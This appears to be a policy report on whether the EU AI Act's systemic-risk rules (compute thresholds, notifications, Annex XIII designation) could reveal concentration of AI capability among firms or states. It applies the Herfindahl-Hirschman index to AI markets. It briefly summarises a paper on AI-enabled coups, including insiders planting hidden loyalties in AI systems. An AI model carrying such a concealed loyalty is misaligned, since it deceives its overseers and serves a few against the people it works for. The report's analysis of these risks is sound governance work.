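# Can the EU's systemic-risk powers over general-purpose AI detect concentration of AI capability?

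## What are the EU's systemic-risk powers, and what would count as detecting concentration?

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Most of it deals with AI products and their uses, which the European Commission's *AI Act* overview page sorts into four levels of risk. The Act bans some practices, such as social scoring, and attaches conditions to high-risk uses, such as software that sorts job applications. It sets lighter disclosure duties for chatbots and a few other products, and does not regulate other AI products and uses.

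A different part of the Act regulates the models inside the products. A model needs other components, such as a user interface, before people can use it as a product, and one model can be used in many products. The Act therefore has rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of distinct tasks and which other developers can build into their own software. Large generative models, which produce text, images or video, are the typical case. The AI Office, part of the European Commission (the EU's executive body), is the sole supervisor of the companies that offer these models. A recital of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law amending the Act, describes the Commission's competence over them as exclusive. Central supervision is a better starting point for observing the whole field than dividing the work among 27 national regulators.

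The AI Office has its strongest powers over the most capable general-purpose models, which fall into an extra tier for models with "systemic risk". Could those powers show that the most capable AI is becoming concentrated in a few companies or states? Legislators wrote the powers to manage dangers arising from models, not to track who holds AI, so they could detect concentration poorly and still serve their intended purpose.

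### The systemic-risk tier

The systemic-risk tier depends on two definitions, both given on the European Commission's *Article 3* page. Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities as those at least as great as the best general-purpose models have shown. Article 3(65) defines a systemic risk as one that is "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models", has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale along the value chain (the line of firms from the model's developer to the final user). The impact may come from the model's reach, or from actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

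The first definition is relative, so applying it literally requires some idea of where the frontier lies and which models have reached it. That is close to identifying who leads. But the test has only two outcomes, so a model that just matches the best and one that far surpasses the rest both count as high-impact. The second definition ties the risk to what models can do and does not mention how many companies own them.

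The legislators' reasoning is in *Recital 111* of the AI Act, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the articles. Systemic risks result from particularly high capabilities, and people may not understand the full range of a model's capabilities until it is on the market. The amount of computation used in training is one available approximation of capabilities, so the law presumes that models trained with more than a set amount have high-impact capabilities. The Commission can also designate individual models that have equivalent capabilities or impact.

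The duties fall on the provider, meaning the company, public authority or other body that develops a model, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. Providers of models in the systemic-risk tier must notify the European Commission of those models and assess and reduce their systemic risks. To enforce these duties, the Commission can request information, request access to a model to evaluate it, require measures against a risk, impose fines, and ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

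The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of 2025 sets out how providers can show they meet their duties under the Act. The Commission says most of the relevant providers have signed it.

### Dates

The duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission's power to enforce them began on 2 August 2026. In between, providers had to comply but the AI Office could not compel them. It relied on "technical compliance dialogues", which are talks with providers about how they assess and reduce risk. The Commission still describes these talks as its first tool of choice and keeps its formal powers for cases where talking is not enough. For models already on the market before 2 August 2025, the Act applies only from 2 August 2027, as the European Commission explains in its answers to common questions.

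The Digital Omnibus delayed other parts of the Act. It is dated 8 July 2026 and came into force on 27 July, six days before enforcement was due to start, according to the law firm White & Case in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The reasons given in its recitals are late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities. The rules for high-risk uses moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for high-risk AI inside regulated products moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The timetable for general-purpose AI did not change, and the AI Office took up its powers on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's announcement, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The announcement lists the large-scale harms the Commission is concerned about, including chemical, biological and nuclear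 incidents, loss of control over AI, cyberattacks, manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

The Omnibus also slightly widened the AI Office's supervision of AI products. The office already supervised products whose maker had also developed the underlying model. It now also supervises products whose maker and model developer are separate companies within one undertaking, roughly a single business group. To apply that rule, officials have to know which companies belong to the same group.

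### Why anyone would want to detect concentration

One reason is political. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar ask how a small group could use advanced AI to seize power. They start from the premise that coups, and illegitimate rule generally, have always needed many people to cooperate. Soldiers can refuse to fire, and officials can stall or leak. If AI systems can do their work, these people can no longer block illegitimate rule by refusing to cooperate.

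The three authors describe several ways this could happen. Leaders could replace staff who are loyal to the law with AI that is openly loyal to them. Someone inside a developer could build a hidden loyalty into a system, and it could survive when governments and armies adopt that system. A few people could also have sole access to capabilities in strategy, weapons design or cyberattack that nobody else can match. Concentration matters most in this last case, because the risk depends on how far ahead the leading group is. A usurper would face opponents with the same tools if half a dozen independent groups had comparable systems, but not if one group were far ahead and few outsiders knew it. The argument concerns systems that surpass human experts in the relevant fields, and there is no historical case to test it against. It does give governments a reason to want to learn of such a gap before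 someone uses it.

The economic case for expecting concentration rests on costs. In *Concentrating Intelligence*, Korinek and Vipra (2024) study the market for foundation models, which is what economists usually call the Act's general-purpose models. Training such a model is a large fixed cost. They cite an estimate that the computing alone for Google's Gemini Ultra cost $130 million in 2023, and spending on computing for frontier systems had been roughly tripling each year. Running the finished model for one more customer costs little. When fixed costs are high and running costs are low, the largest seller has the lowest average cost, and as the fixed cost rises, a market of a given size supports fewer firms. But the market is also growing, and Korinek and Vipra do not claim to know whether it will grow faster than the fixed cost.

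Korinek and Vipra add a mechanism that older digital markets lacked, which they call an intelligence feedback loop. Developers use their own models to write code and do research, so a lab with better in-house models develops its next model sooner. If further progress does not get harder too quickly, the leader extends its lead and may end up with a monopoly. In the extreme case, where AI can do any cognitive work, they expect market concentration to turn into political and social power as well.

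Their own evidence from the time points the other way, as they acknowledge. When they first circulated the paper in September 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 was clearly ahead. By November 2024, 16 labs had produced models that beat the original GPT-4 on a popular leaderboard. That evidence is now two years old, but it shows that a lead that looks settled can disappear in 14 months, so a monitor that reports annually could miss both the start and the end of one.

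Concentration is also not bad by definition. Korinek and Vipra accept that fierce competition may tempt developers to skimp on safety, and that if AI becomes dangerous enough, it may be necessary to limit competition. They also report the view that AI's economic effects will be small, in which case the structure of this market hardly matters. Detecting concentration means establishing who holds which AI capabilities. Whether anyone should break it up is a later question, and people on both sides need that information.

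### Five questions for a monitor

The AI Office, or anyone else trying to detect concentration, would have to find out much the same things whether the concern is coups or markets.

1. Who has the most capable models, and by what margin? A ranking gives the first half only. On the leaderboard that Korinek and Vipra used, where people compare two models' answers and pick the better one, the top model in November 2024 led the runner-up by 37 points. That translates into winning about 55% of comparisons. A lead that wins 95% of them would produce exactly the same ranking. The leaderboard also covered only models that the public could try.

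2. Who holds the computing power? Computing power decides who can train the next model and how many copies of the present one can run. "Holds" is slippery here, since a developer may own its data centres or rent them, and somebody else makes the chips. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, puts three companies at 63% of cloud infrastructure, one firm at about 86% of AI accelerators (the specialised chips), and a single company, ASML, at 100% of the machines that print the most advanced chips.

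3. Who owns or directs the developers? Share registers answer part of this. In 2024 Microsoft and Nvidia were investors in OpenAI, Alphabet and Amazon in Anthropic, and Alibaba and Tencent in the Chinese lab Moonshot. Direction can also change hands with no takeover at all. That March, Microsoft hired the founders and most of the staff of the start-up Inflection alongside a $650 million licensing deal. Inflection still existed afterwards, and a register of companies would have shown nothing unusual.

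4. Who may use the strongest models? Before GPT-4's general release, OpenAI gave early access to a few firms, including Stripe and Morgan Stanley. Google and Anthropic brought early models to Europe later than elsewhere. A developer can also keep its best model for its own staff. In each case a capability exists and some people have it while others, perhaps including the regulator, do not.

5. How far do others depend on them? A customer who could change supplier next week is in a different position from one who could not, even if both pay the same bill today. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) traces part of the difference to know-how. A firm that builds on one family of models learns that family's habits, which makes the next version from the same developer cheaper to adopt than a rival's. Publicly available tools and guidance push the other way, since they help the firm adapt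 a competitor's model.

Spending is a poor guide to dependence. Akimitsu gives the example of gallium, a metal used in chips. Gallium is a negligible part of a chip's cost, so even a steep price rise barely matters to the chipmaker, but an embargo would matter a great deal because the chip can't be made without it. A hospital or ministry that has built its work around one AI model could likewise be paying very little for something it can't do without.

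### Capability, market share and control

People use "concentration" to describe at least three different things, and they often treat evidence about one as evidence about another. Capability is what a model can do. Market share is the portion of use or spending that goes to the model. Control is the ability to make decisions about the model, such as who trains it, who gets access and what it refuses to do.

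Korinek and Vipra's figures show that the AI market can look concentrated when measured by sales but competitive when measured by model capability. In late 2024, the four leading labs' models were close substitutes, with the top model winning fewer than 58% of comparisons against the fourth. Spending was much less evenly spread at the end of 2023, when products running on OpenAI's models took 69% of spending on generative AI and Google took 7%. These figures are almost a year apart, so the comparison isn't clean, but the paper reports that OpenAI still led clearly in users and revenue when the capability scores had converged.

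The opposite pattern is just as possible and probably more worrying. A lab could have a model far more capable than anyone else's but a market share of zero, because it sells nothing based on that model.

Control is the hardest of the three to observe, because it depends on contracts, voting rights and sometimes a government's legal authority over a company. Under the AI Act, a provider is whoever puts the model on the market under its own name. This does not capture control, because the provider may answer to a parent company, a large investor, or the cloud firm that supplies the computing.

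### The Herfindahl-Hirschman index

Competition authorities have a standard number for how concentrated a market is, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. To compute it, take each participant's percentage share of the market, square it, and add up the squares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index measures market concentration by adding the squares of firms' percentage market shares. A market with a single firm scores 100², or 10,000, the maximum. Squaring gives large shares extra weight, so a market with one large firm and many small ones scores higher than a market with the same number of equal-sized firms. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score. United States agencies treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

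Suppose four developers each have 25% of a market. Each contributes 25² = 625 to the index, for a total of 2,500. If one owner controls three of the four, the relevant shares are 75% and 25%, and the index rises to 5,625 + 625 = 6,250, the equivalent of 1.6 equal-sized firms. The four models still have the same names, training compute and test results, so a list of them looks identical in both cases. A list of the four providers also looks identical if the three companies under common control keep their separate names.

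The result depends on which unit one counts, as current data on AI also show. Akimitsu computes the index for use of frontier models on OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many companies' models, and gets about 1,150 for July 2026, equivalent to nearly nine equal firms. Counting the frontier models each organisation released in 2025 gives about 490, equivalent to about twenty equal developers. Counting releases by the developer's country gives a far higher index, about 5,540 for 2026 up to July.

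All three figures need to be read with caution. OpenRouter's customers have chosen a service for mixing models, so we would expect their use to be spread out. The count of releases included 164 "frontier" models in 2025, which shows that many organisations can build a strong model, but not that many share the lead. The country figure for 2026 is based on 23 models released by July. In 2025, the last full year, Chinese organisations released 79 of the 164 models and American ones 68. Those two shares alone contribute about 4,040 to the index, and the other 17 models could add little more than 100. The 2025 total is a good deal lower than the 2026 figure, but it is still far above the American threshold and contrasts sharply with the results by firm.

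*Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) takes the same precaution with openly downloadable models, tracking concentration separately by model, developer and nation. Its data come from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing such models, so they exclude closed models, which customers can pay to use but not download.

The index also needs quantities that add up to a whole, such as sales, users, chips or data-centre capacity. This limit matters for AI in particular because capability does not add up in this way. There is no total stock of capability of which a lab could hold 30%, and a test score of 90 does not mean twice as much capability as a score of 45. The index can therefore help with the questions about computing power and, less directly, dependence. For the first question, about the most capable models, a monitor needs to measure the gap in capability on tests hard enough to reveal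 it. Even where the index fits, it does not prove market power. Akimitsu repeats a familiar warning from competition economics that a firm's share may rise simply because it is better at the job.

The index is hard to calculate when one firm has partial control of another, because the result depends on whether they count as one firm or two. At the end of 2023, 69% of spending went to OpenAI's models, with 39 points coming through OpenAI's own products and 30 through Microsoft's. The two companies add 39² + 30² = 2,421 to the index if they are counted separately, but 69² = 4,761 if they are counted as one. By late 2024, Microsoft had invested close to $14 billion in OpenAI and was its exclusive cloud supplier, which is a reason to count them as one, but Microsoft was also developing competing models, which is a reason to count them separately. Deciding requires the terms of the investment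 and the cloud contract, which market shares don't show.

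## How does a model come under the systemic-risk rules?

The AI Office can examine a model most closely once the AI Act classifies it as posing systemic risk. For that to happen, the developer must have placed the model on the EU market, and the model must be general-purpose. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally qualifies as general-purpose if its developer used more than 10^23 FLOP (floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of training) to train it and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. A model that can only play chess or transcribe speech does not qualify, however much computing went into it. The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

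According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a general-purpose AI model comes under the systemic-risk rules if it has high-impact capabilities or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

### The compute threshold and the duty to notify

The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, a hundred times the guideline figure for a general-purpose model. It does not set a test score for these capabilities. The Commission can change the compute threshold through a delegated act, a secondary rule that the European Parliament or the Council of the EU can block. The Digital Omnibus left the threshold unchanged.

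A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will, according to the European Commission's *Article 52* page. Under the guidelines, developers should estimate the total computing power before the large pre-training run, the main stage in which a model learns from bulk data, because they reserve that power well in advance. If the estimate meets the threshold, they should notify the Commission then. The AI Office can therefore learn of a model before anyone outside the company can use it.

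The notification contains little information. Under the guidelines, the provider gives its estimated compute to two significant figures and describes how it calculated the estimate. The estimate may be off by up to 30% either way, so a reported 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP could mean anything from about 1.6 to 3.0 × 10^25. The guidelines do not require the provider to say who owns it, whose data centres it uses or who will get access to the model. The notification does give the AI Office early notice that a particular company has the means to train at this scale.

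The number of notifications can also differ from the number of new products. The guidelines treat everything a provider does to a model after the start of its large pre-training run as part of the same model's life. A company that releases three much-improved versions built on one run could therefore notify the Commission once, while a competitor that trains each version from scratch could notify it three times.

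The gap is more serious for models that reach the frontier with little compute. Under Article 51, a model with frontier capabilities belongs in the tier whatever its compute. But under the guidelines, until the Commission adopts other benchmarks, developers must notify only if their model meets the compute threshold or is a large modification of a model already in the tier. A newcomer that matched the leaders with 8 × 10^24 FLOP would not have to notify anyone. Developers can reduce the compute they need through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. The guidelines let them leave the compute used to train the stronger model out of their count. Successful newcomers are evidence against concentration, so a monitor who relied on notifications could think the frontier more concentrated than it is.

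### Arguing out of the tier

A provider can argue in its notification that its model is an exception. It would usually argue that the model does not match the most advanced ones despite its training compute. The provider must support this with what it knows of the model's capabilities, including benchmark results (scores on standard tests) or forecast results if training is unfinished. The Commission also strongly advises it to describe anything else that affects capability, such as the model's size, training data and expected use of tools.

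The provider bears the burden of proof. The Commission considers the test results and how far the compute exceeds the threshold, and it accepts only arguments that "manifestly" call the presumption into question. It does not accept safety measures as a reason for leaving the tier, because a model with good safeguards still poses the risks they are meant to reduce. The provider's duties continue while the Commission decides. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end when it informs the provider. The provider must then notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

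These exchanges could give the AI Office some of its best evidence of how far the leaders are ahead of the rest. Officials have to compare the model with the most advanced ones at the time of the notification, and the provider has to show where it falls short of them. However, the evidence comes from companies that say they are behind. A company that is far ahead has no grounds for a rebuttal, so it has no reason to submit the comparison that would reveal its lead.

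### Companies that modify another company's model

Many companies further train somebody else's model. Under the guidelines, such a company becomes the provider of a new model only if it significantly changes the original's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original's training compute. If the original was a systemic-risk model, the Commission presumes that the new model also has high-impact capabilities, and the company that modified it must notify the Commission.

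If the original model took 6 × 10^25 FLOP to train, a company that modifies it becomes a provider when the modification uses more than 2 × 10^25 FLOP. The company could use 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP and, on this test alone, have no duties as a provider, although a company that used the same amount to train its own model would exceed the general compute threshold. If the modifier doesn't know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it, the cutoff is a third of the general threshold, about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

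The Commission chose a relative test because a given amount of extra training data takes more compute on a larger model. It acknowledges in the guidelines that few modifications may currently qualify, and its *General FAQ* presents the high bar as a way to spare most developers the paperwork. The high bar is reasonable for managing risk, since most small changes barely change a model's dangers, but it leaves the AI Office without a systematic record of who builds on whose models. If five hundred European companies each adapted the same American or Chinese model with a modest amount of extra training, none would have to notify, and the notifications would not show their common dependence.

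Under the guidelines, a model's provider can also be a company that did not develop it. Suppose a developer outside the EU supplies a model to another company and clearly forbids its distribution and use in the EU. If that company builds the model into a product and sells the product in the EU anyway, the Commission treats the company as the model's provider. The AI Office would then be dealing with a provider that may know little about how the model was made.

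### Designation by the Commission

The Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts. It has had this power since 2 August 2025.

Sometimes the Commission designates a model because its provider failed to give the required notification. The duties then apply from the moment the model qualified, and the Commission may fine the provider. In other cases the model has not met the threshold, but the Commission concludes from the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent. The duties then start when the Commission informs the provider.

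A provider whose model the Commission has designated under Annex XIII can ask for a reassessment after six months. The request must give "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the decision, and if the Commission upholds the designation, the provider must wait at least another six months to ask again. Article 52 contains no such review for models classified through the compute threshold. Their providers can argue against classification only when they notify the Commission. A model that was at the frontier in 2025 could therefore stay in the systemic-risk tier long after its rivals have overtaken it, unless the Commission changes the threshold.

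Annex XIII has seven criteria:

- (a) the number of parameters, which are the adjustable values that a model learns in training;
- (b) the quality or size of the training data;
- (c) the training compute, or substitutes such as the cost, time or energy of training;
- (d) the kinds of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences;
- (e) results on capability tests, including the model's autonomy, its ability to learn new tasks and the tools it can use;
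- (f) whether the model has a high impact on the EU's internal market because of its reach, which the Act presumes at 10,000 registered business users established in the EU;
- (g) the number of registered end-users.

Recital 111 of the AI Act calls for an overall assessment of the criteria, so a model need not score highly on all of them. The European Commission has said, for example, that autonomy or tool use can be decisive for models that run AI agents. Criteria (a) to (e) describe the model and its training, and (f) and (g) describe its users. None of the seven concerns the provider's owners, suppliers or competitors.

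### ESM3, a candidate below the threshold

ESM3 is a family of protein-design models that take part of a protein's sequence, structure or function and fill in the rest. Its training took about 10^24 FLOP, roughly a tenth of the compute threshold. Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* that the Commission could designate it anyway. They point out that ESM3 is at the frontier of protein design and that Annex XIII mentions biological sequences, which suggests that the legislators had biological risks in mind. They also judge that ESM3 could make four of the seven steps towards a biological attack easier. Anyone can download its smallest version.

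The obstacle is that ESM3 must first qualify as a general-purpose model. It neither takes in nor produces human language, so it fails the guidelines' rule of thumb, and the guidelines list models of "physical systems" as an example of what is out of scope. Qureshi and colleagues reply that the Act leaves "significant generality" undefined and that one of its recitals attributes generality to models with at least a billion parameters and broad training. ESM3's smallest version has 1.4 billion parameters. They conclude that the Act does not meaningfully regulate ESM3 at present. They think the quickest remedy is for the Commission to read "general-purpose" more broadly and then designate the model. They would also like the Commission to revise the guidelines, which it can do without new legislation.

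The paper's legal argument is stronger than its evidence of danger. The paper bases its risk ratings on judgement and ESM3's documentation, without experiments, and acknowledges that other researchers doubt whether today's biological models add much to real-world risk. The legal argument holds even if those doubts are right. A model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP can still be designated, unless a narrow reading of "general-purpose" excludes it. Under the current guidelines, the systemic-risk powers would not apply if one company gained a commanding lead in protein design with a model like ESM3.

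### Do the reach criteria measure market position?

Criteria (f) and (g) look the most promising for detecting concentration because they concern a model's place in the market. Under (f), having 10,000 business users creates only a presumption of high impact on the internal market, which the Commission then weighs with the other criteria. Criterion (g) has no numerical threshold.

Both criteria count a model's users without measuring its share of the market. A model with 12,000 business users meets the presumption whether the market has 15,000 such users or two million. Several rivals can meet it at once, which would be a sign of competition.

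Counting business users by model also hides common ownership. If one group offered four models, each to a different 8,000 businesses, it would serve 32,000 businesses without any of its models reaching 10,000.

The criteria are no better at capturing dependence. If three models have 40,000 business users each, those users could be the same 40,000 businesses, able to switch between the models in an afternoon, or three separate groups that have each built their work around one model. Each model's user count would be the same in both cases. A company that registered and tried the model once also counts as much as a bank that runs its customer service on it.

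Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025) make the fullest attempt to make reach measurable in *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, an external study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre. They define reach as the number of people who interact directly with a given model. They propose that organisations with many users report monthly how many people sent each model more than a set number of requests through an app or an API (a connection that lets other software use the model). API figures alone would understate reach, because a single API customer may run an app with a million users. They reject public proxies such as downloads and search traffic because these give too little information about actual use, and surveys because people often don't know which model they are using. That leaves the organisations that make the model available as the only good source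 of data.

Those organisations would include cloud services that host other companies' models. The study leaves open whether the AI Act allows the Commission to demand such reports. If it does, the AI Office could add up each model's users across all hosts, and could then easily estimate rough market shares by model and by provider. The totals would still be imprecise because some people use several models.

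Röttger and colleagues, however, worry that a popular model with a political or cultural bias could gradually shift what millions of people believe. They explicitly leave out unequal access to AI and the use of models in critical services such as healthcare and finance, partly because the Act regulates specific models. Both omissions matter for concentration because they concern who may use the strongest models and where dependence on them would do the most harm.

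### Could the Commission add a criterion about concentration?

Article 52(4) allows the Commission to adopt delegated acts that amend Annex XIII by "specifying and updating the criteria set out in that Annex". This clearly covers changes to the seven existing criteria. The Commission could define a business user more precisely, change the threshold of 10,000 business users, or set a number of end-users above which it presumes a high impact.

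The Commission's power to add a new criterion is more doubtful. Article 51(3) lets it "supplement" the benchmarks and indicators for high-impact capabilities, but Article 52(4) does not use that word. EU case law also requires legislators to put the essential rules on a subject in the basic legislation and bars them from delegating those rules. The *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), addressed to the Commission's vice-president Henna Virkkunen, quotes a Court of Justice judgment (case C-355/10) on this point. The letter was about the Code of Practice, but the principle would also apply to an amendment of Annex XIII.

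The Commission's room to add criteria to Annex XIII depends on what they would measure, because the Annex is meant to establish whether a particular model has capabilities or an impact equivalent to those of frontier models. The share of EU businesses that use a model would probably fit, as would the number of hospitals or banks that could not easily replace it. Both describe the model's impact on the internal market, so the Commission could present them as more exact measures of reach. They would also bring the Annex closer to measuring market share and dependence.

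Ownership would be much harder to add as a criterion. Two identical models have the same capabilities whether or not their providers have the same owner, and however many of the world's AI chips each provider holds. A criterion based on ownership or chip share would change what the Act means by systemic risk, which would almost certainly require Parliament and the Council to amend the Act itself.

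Even if a new criterion were lawful, the Commission would still have to obtain the figures from providers, and from their competitors if it wanted to calculate shares. Annex XIII governs what the Commission considers when it designates a model, but does not oblige companies to report anything.

### The public list of systemic-risk models

Article 52(6) requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets and other confidential information. In principle, this would let the public see which providers have models in the tier.

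The Commission does not appear to have published the list. In the autumn of 2026, its pages on Articles 51 and 52 linked to the guidelines but not to a list. In September 2026, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, the Commission also declined to say which model versions were available in the EU, according to a report by the German news site heise cited in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026).

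The AI Office evidently has at least a working list of its own. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026 and asked providers of systemic-risk models additional questions about their extra duties. Officials could hardly have done this without deciding which providers those were. The public has had only a rough indication of their number. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a set of questions and answers from before the Code of Practice was finished, said that "a handful of companies" developed such models and that this might change.

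A published list would still be useful. Article 52(6) does not specify what each entry must contain, but if the list named models and their providers, outsiders could count the companies in the systemic-risk tier and track the number over time. A fall from twelve providers to three, for example, would be a good reason to investigate.

Counting the entries on the list would be as misleading as counting notifications, and models that have fallen behind could stay on it. The confidentiality exception might also keep some models off the list, most plausibly those a provider has notified but not yet announced.

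The list would provide little information about ownership beyond the providers' names. A named provider could be a subsidiary, or a company that sells a product built on someone else's model. To find out whether the same people control two listed providers, a reader would have to look up their shareholders, voting rights and contracts elsewhere. Article 52 does not require the Commission to collect that information.

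## What does training compute show about who leads?

Models usually enter the systemic-risk tier because their training compute crosses a threshold. Providers must report the amount to the AI Office, so it is an obvious place to look for signs of who leads and by how much.

### Calculating training compute

Developers of large language models can estimate it with a short formula:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) that the model reads in training. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), an external study for the Joint Research Centre, explains the factor of six in 6ND. Running a token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, and working backwards through the model to find out how each parameter should change takes about four more.

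Take a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text:

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

That is below the compute threshold of 10^25. A model with 400 billion parameters, trained on the same text, is well above it:

6 × (400 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

The smaller model would also cross the line if its developer trained it on about 24 trillion tokens.

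The formula omits some computation, mainly the extra needed for very long texts. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B it gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, about 6% less than a fuller calculation. It also counts only the parameters active for each token, which in many models are just a fraction of the total. A 400-billion-parameter model that used 40 billion per token would need 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP for the same text, so a model's advertised size doesn't reliably show whether it exceeds the threshold.

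The other method is based on hardware use. The developer multiplies the number of chips by the running time, the chips' top speed and the share of that speed they reached. In one example from the European Commission's guidelines, a model took 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s, which at half their top speed comes to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. At that rate, 10^25 FLOP takes about 5.6 million chip-hours. The 16,384 H100s that Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B could do that in about two weeks.

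### Why the threshold uses compute

A developer can estimate compute before training starts, whereas a capability test needs a finished model. Other reasons for using compute, according to Erben and colleagues, are that a cloud company could check the figure without seeing how the model works, and that compute tracks cost, so the rules apply to developers with money.

Training compute also correlates with capability. Across 231 language models that Erben and colleagues show, larger training runs led to better predictions of the next token. The correlation is weaker for average scores over many tasks, and compute does not reliably predict how a model will do on any single task. The Commission's guidelines call it an "imperfect proxy", though the most suitable one at present.

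### Where compute and capability come apart

Developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute. Inflection-2.5, from the start-up Inflection, is a small example. Inflection reported training it with 40% of GPT-4's compute. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI development, puts GPT-4 at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, so Inflection-2.5 would have used 8.4 × 10^24, below the 10^25 threshold. Yet it beat its predecessor Inflection-2, which took 10^25, on a range of tests. Epoch lists both models at 10^25, on the assumption that the better one used at least as much compute. Two labs can report the same compute and still differ noticeably in capability because one has better methods. Outsiders can't easily correct for this, since efficiency experiments at frontier scale cost too much.

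The accounting rules hide part of a leading lab's advantage, because the guidelines let developers leave out exploratory research that leads to better training techniques. This research may use most of a lab's development compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to research and experiments rather than final training runs. A lab that can run ten times as many experiments as its rivals should find better methods, but its notification would not include the compute those experiments used.

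Compute figures can also hide a developer's reliance on distillation from a stronger model. The guidelines count the compute used to generate private training data, including samples the developer throws away, but not the compute used to train the stronger model. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) reports that an earlier draft favoured including that compute, and recommends doing so. Excluding it makes sense if the aim is to spare small developers, who may not know how much compute the stronger model took to train. But if a dozen companies distilled good models from the same leading one, their figures would make them look like a dozen independent successes achieved with little compute.

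Reinforcement learning after pre-training, in which a model attempts tasks and software rewards the successful attempts, has further weakened the link between training compute and capability. Erben and colleagues estimate that fine-tuning took about 1% as much compute as pre-training for Meta's largest Llama 3 model. For DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, training after pre-training took around 20% of the total, and the model's reasoning improved by much more than that share would suggest. This compute counts towards the threshold, but a FLOP spent on it may add far more capability than one spent on pre-training, and the total doesn't distinguish between them.

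Erben and colleagues admit that they would not have expected such a shift a year earlier. They also say compute thresholds would become useless if developers kept the same base model and made it much better with later training that used little compute. In 2025 they saw no sign of this across the industry.

Many trained models give better answers if they can use more computing to reason for longer, or to make several attempts and choose the best. The training figure leaves out this extra computing, unless the developer used the same techniques during training. Erben and colleagues think this is right for a rule aimed at developers, because the extra computing usually happens later and is often done by someone else. But it is a serious gap for anyone monitoring concentration, because two organisations with the same model can get quite different results from it if one has a hundred times as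 many chips.

### How many models are over the line?

Epoch AI lists 33 publicly known models that it believes took at least 10^25 FLOP to train, and another 22 that might have. The 33 come from twelve developers. OpenAI has eight, Google six and Anthropic five, and the other nine developers have 14 between them. The newest models on the list date from mid-2025, so by late 2026 the real total must be higher.

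A count of twelve developers may overstate how open the field is, because the estimated training compute of their models varies widely. Inflection-2 is at 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP and xAI's Grok-3 is at 4.6 × 10^26, or 46 times as much, but the threshold treats them the same. Epoch gives an estimate for 25 of the models, and only six of those are within a factor of ten of Grok-3. Those six come from five developers, xAI, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google. The eight models without an estimate all belong to OpenAI or Google, so they could not add a sixth developer.

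Training compute is also an unreliable guide to who leads. Grok-3's estimated training compute is three times the next highest, but by May 2026 Epoch was describing OpenAI and Anthropic as the two leaders in language models.

Several leading developers also don't publish enough information for outsiders to calculate their models' training compute. In those cases, Epoch estimates it from benchmark scores, with an average error of a factor of 2.2. Because benchmarks measure capability, these estimates can't be used as separate evidence of it. The AI Office is better placed because providers must give it their own compute estimates.

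*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) projects that the number of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP will keep growing, with middle estimates of 77 by the end of 2026 and 165 by the end of 2028 (90% range 103 to 306). The method projects the total computing available for AI, assigns part of it to training, and divides that part between large and small models in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. When Kumar and Manning ran it on 2020 to 2023, the actual counts fell within its ranges.

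In a statement published with the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the Code of Practice for systemic-risk models, the chairs and vice-chairs who drafted the Code say they assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have these duties. They warn that hundreds of models may pass the threshold within a few years.

The chairs were counting providers and the forecast counts models, so these numbers conflict less than they seem to. Epoch's twelve developers fit inside the chairs' range, and some of the twelve may not offer their models in the EU. The same twelve could produce 165 models, so a growing model count may just mean that the leaders release more often.

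### Can the count rise while the frontier narrows?

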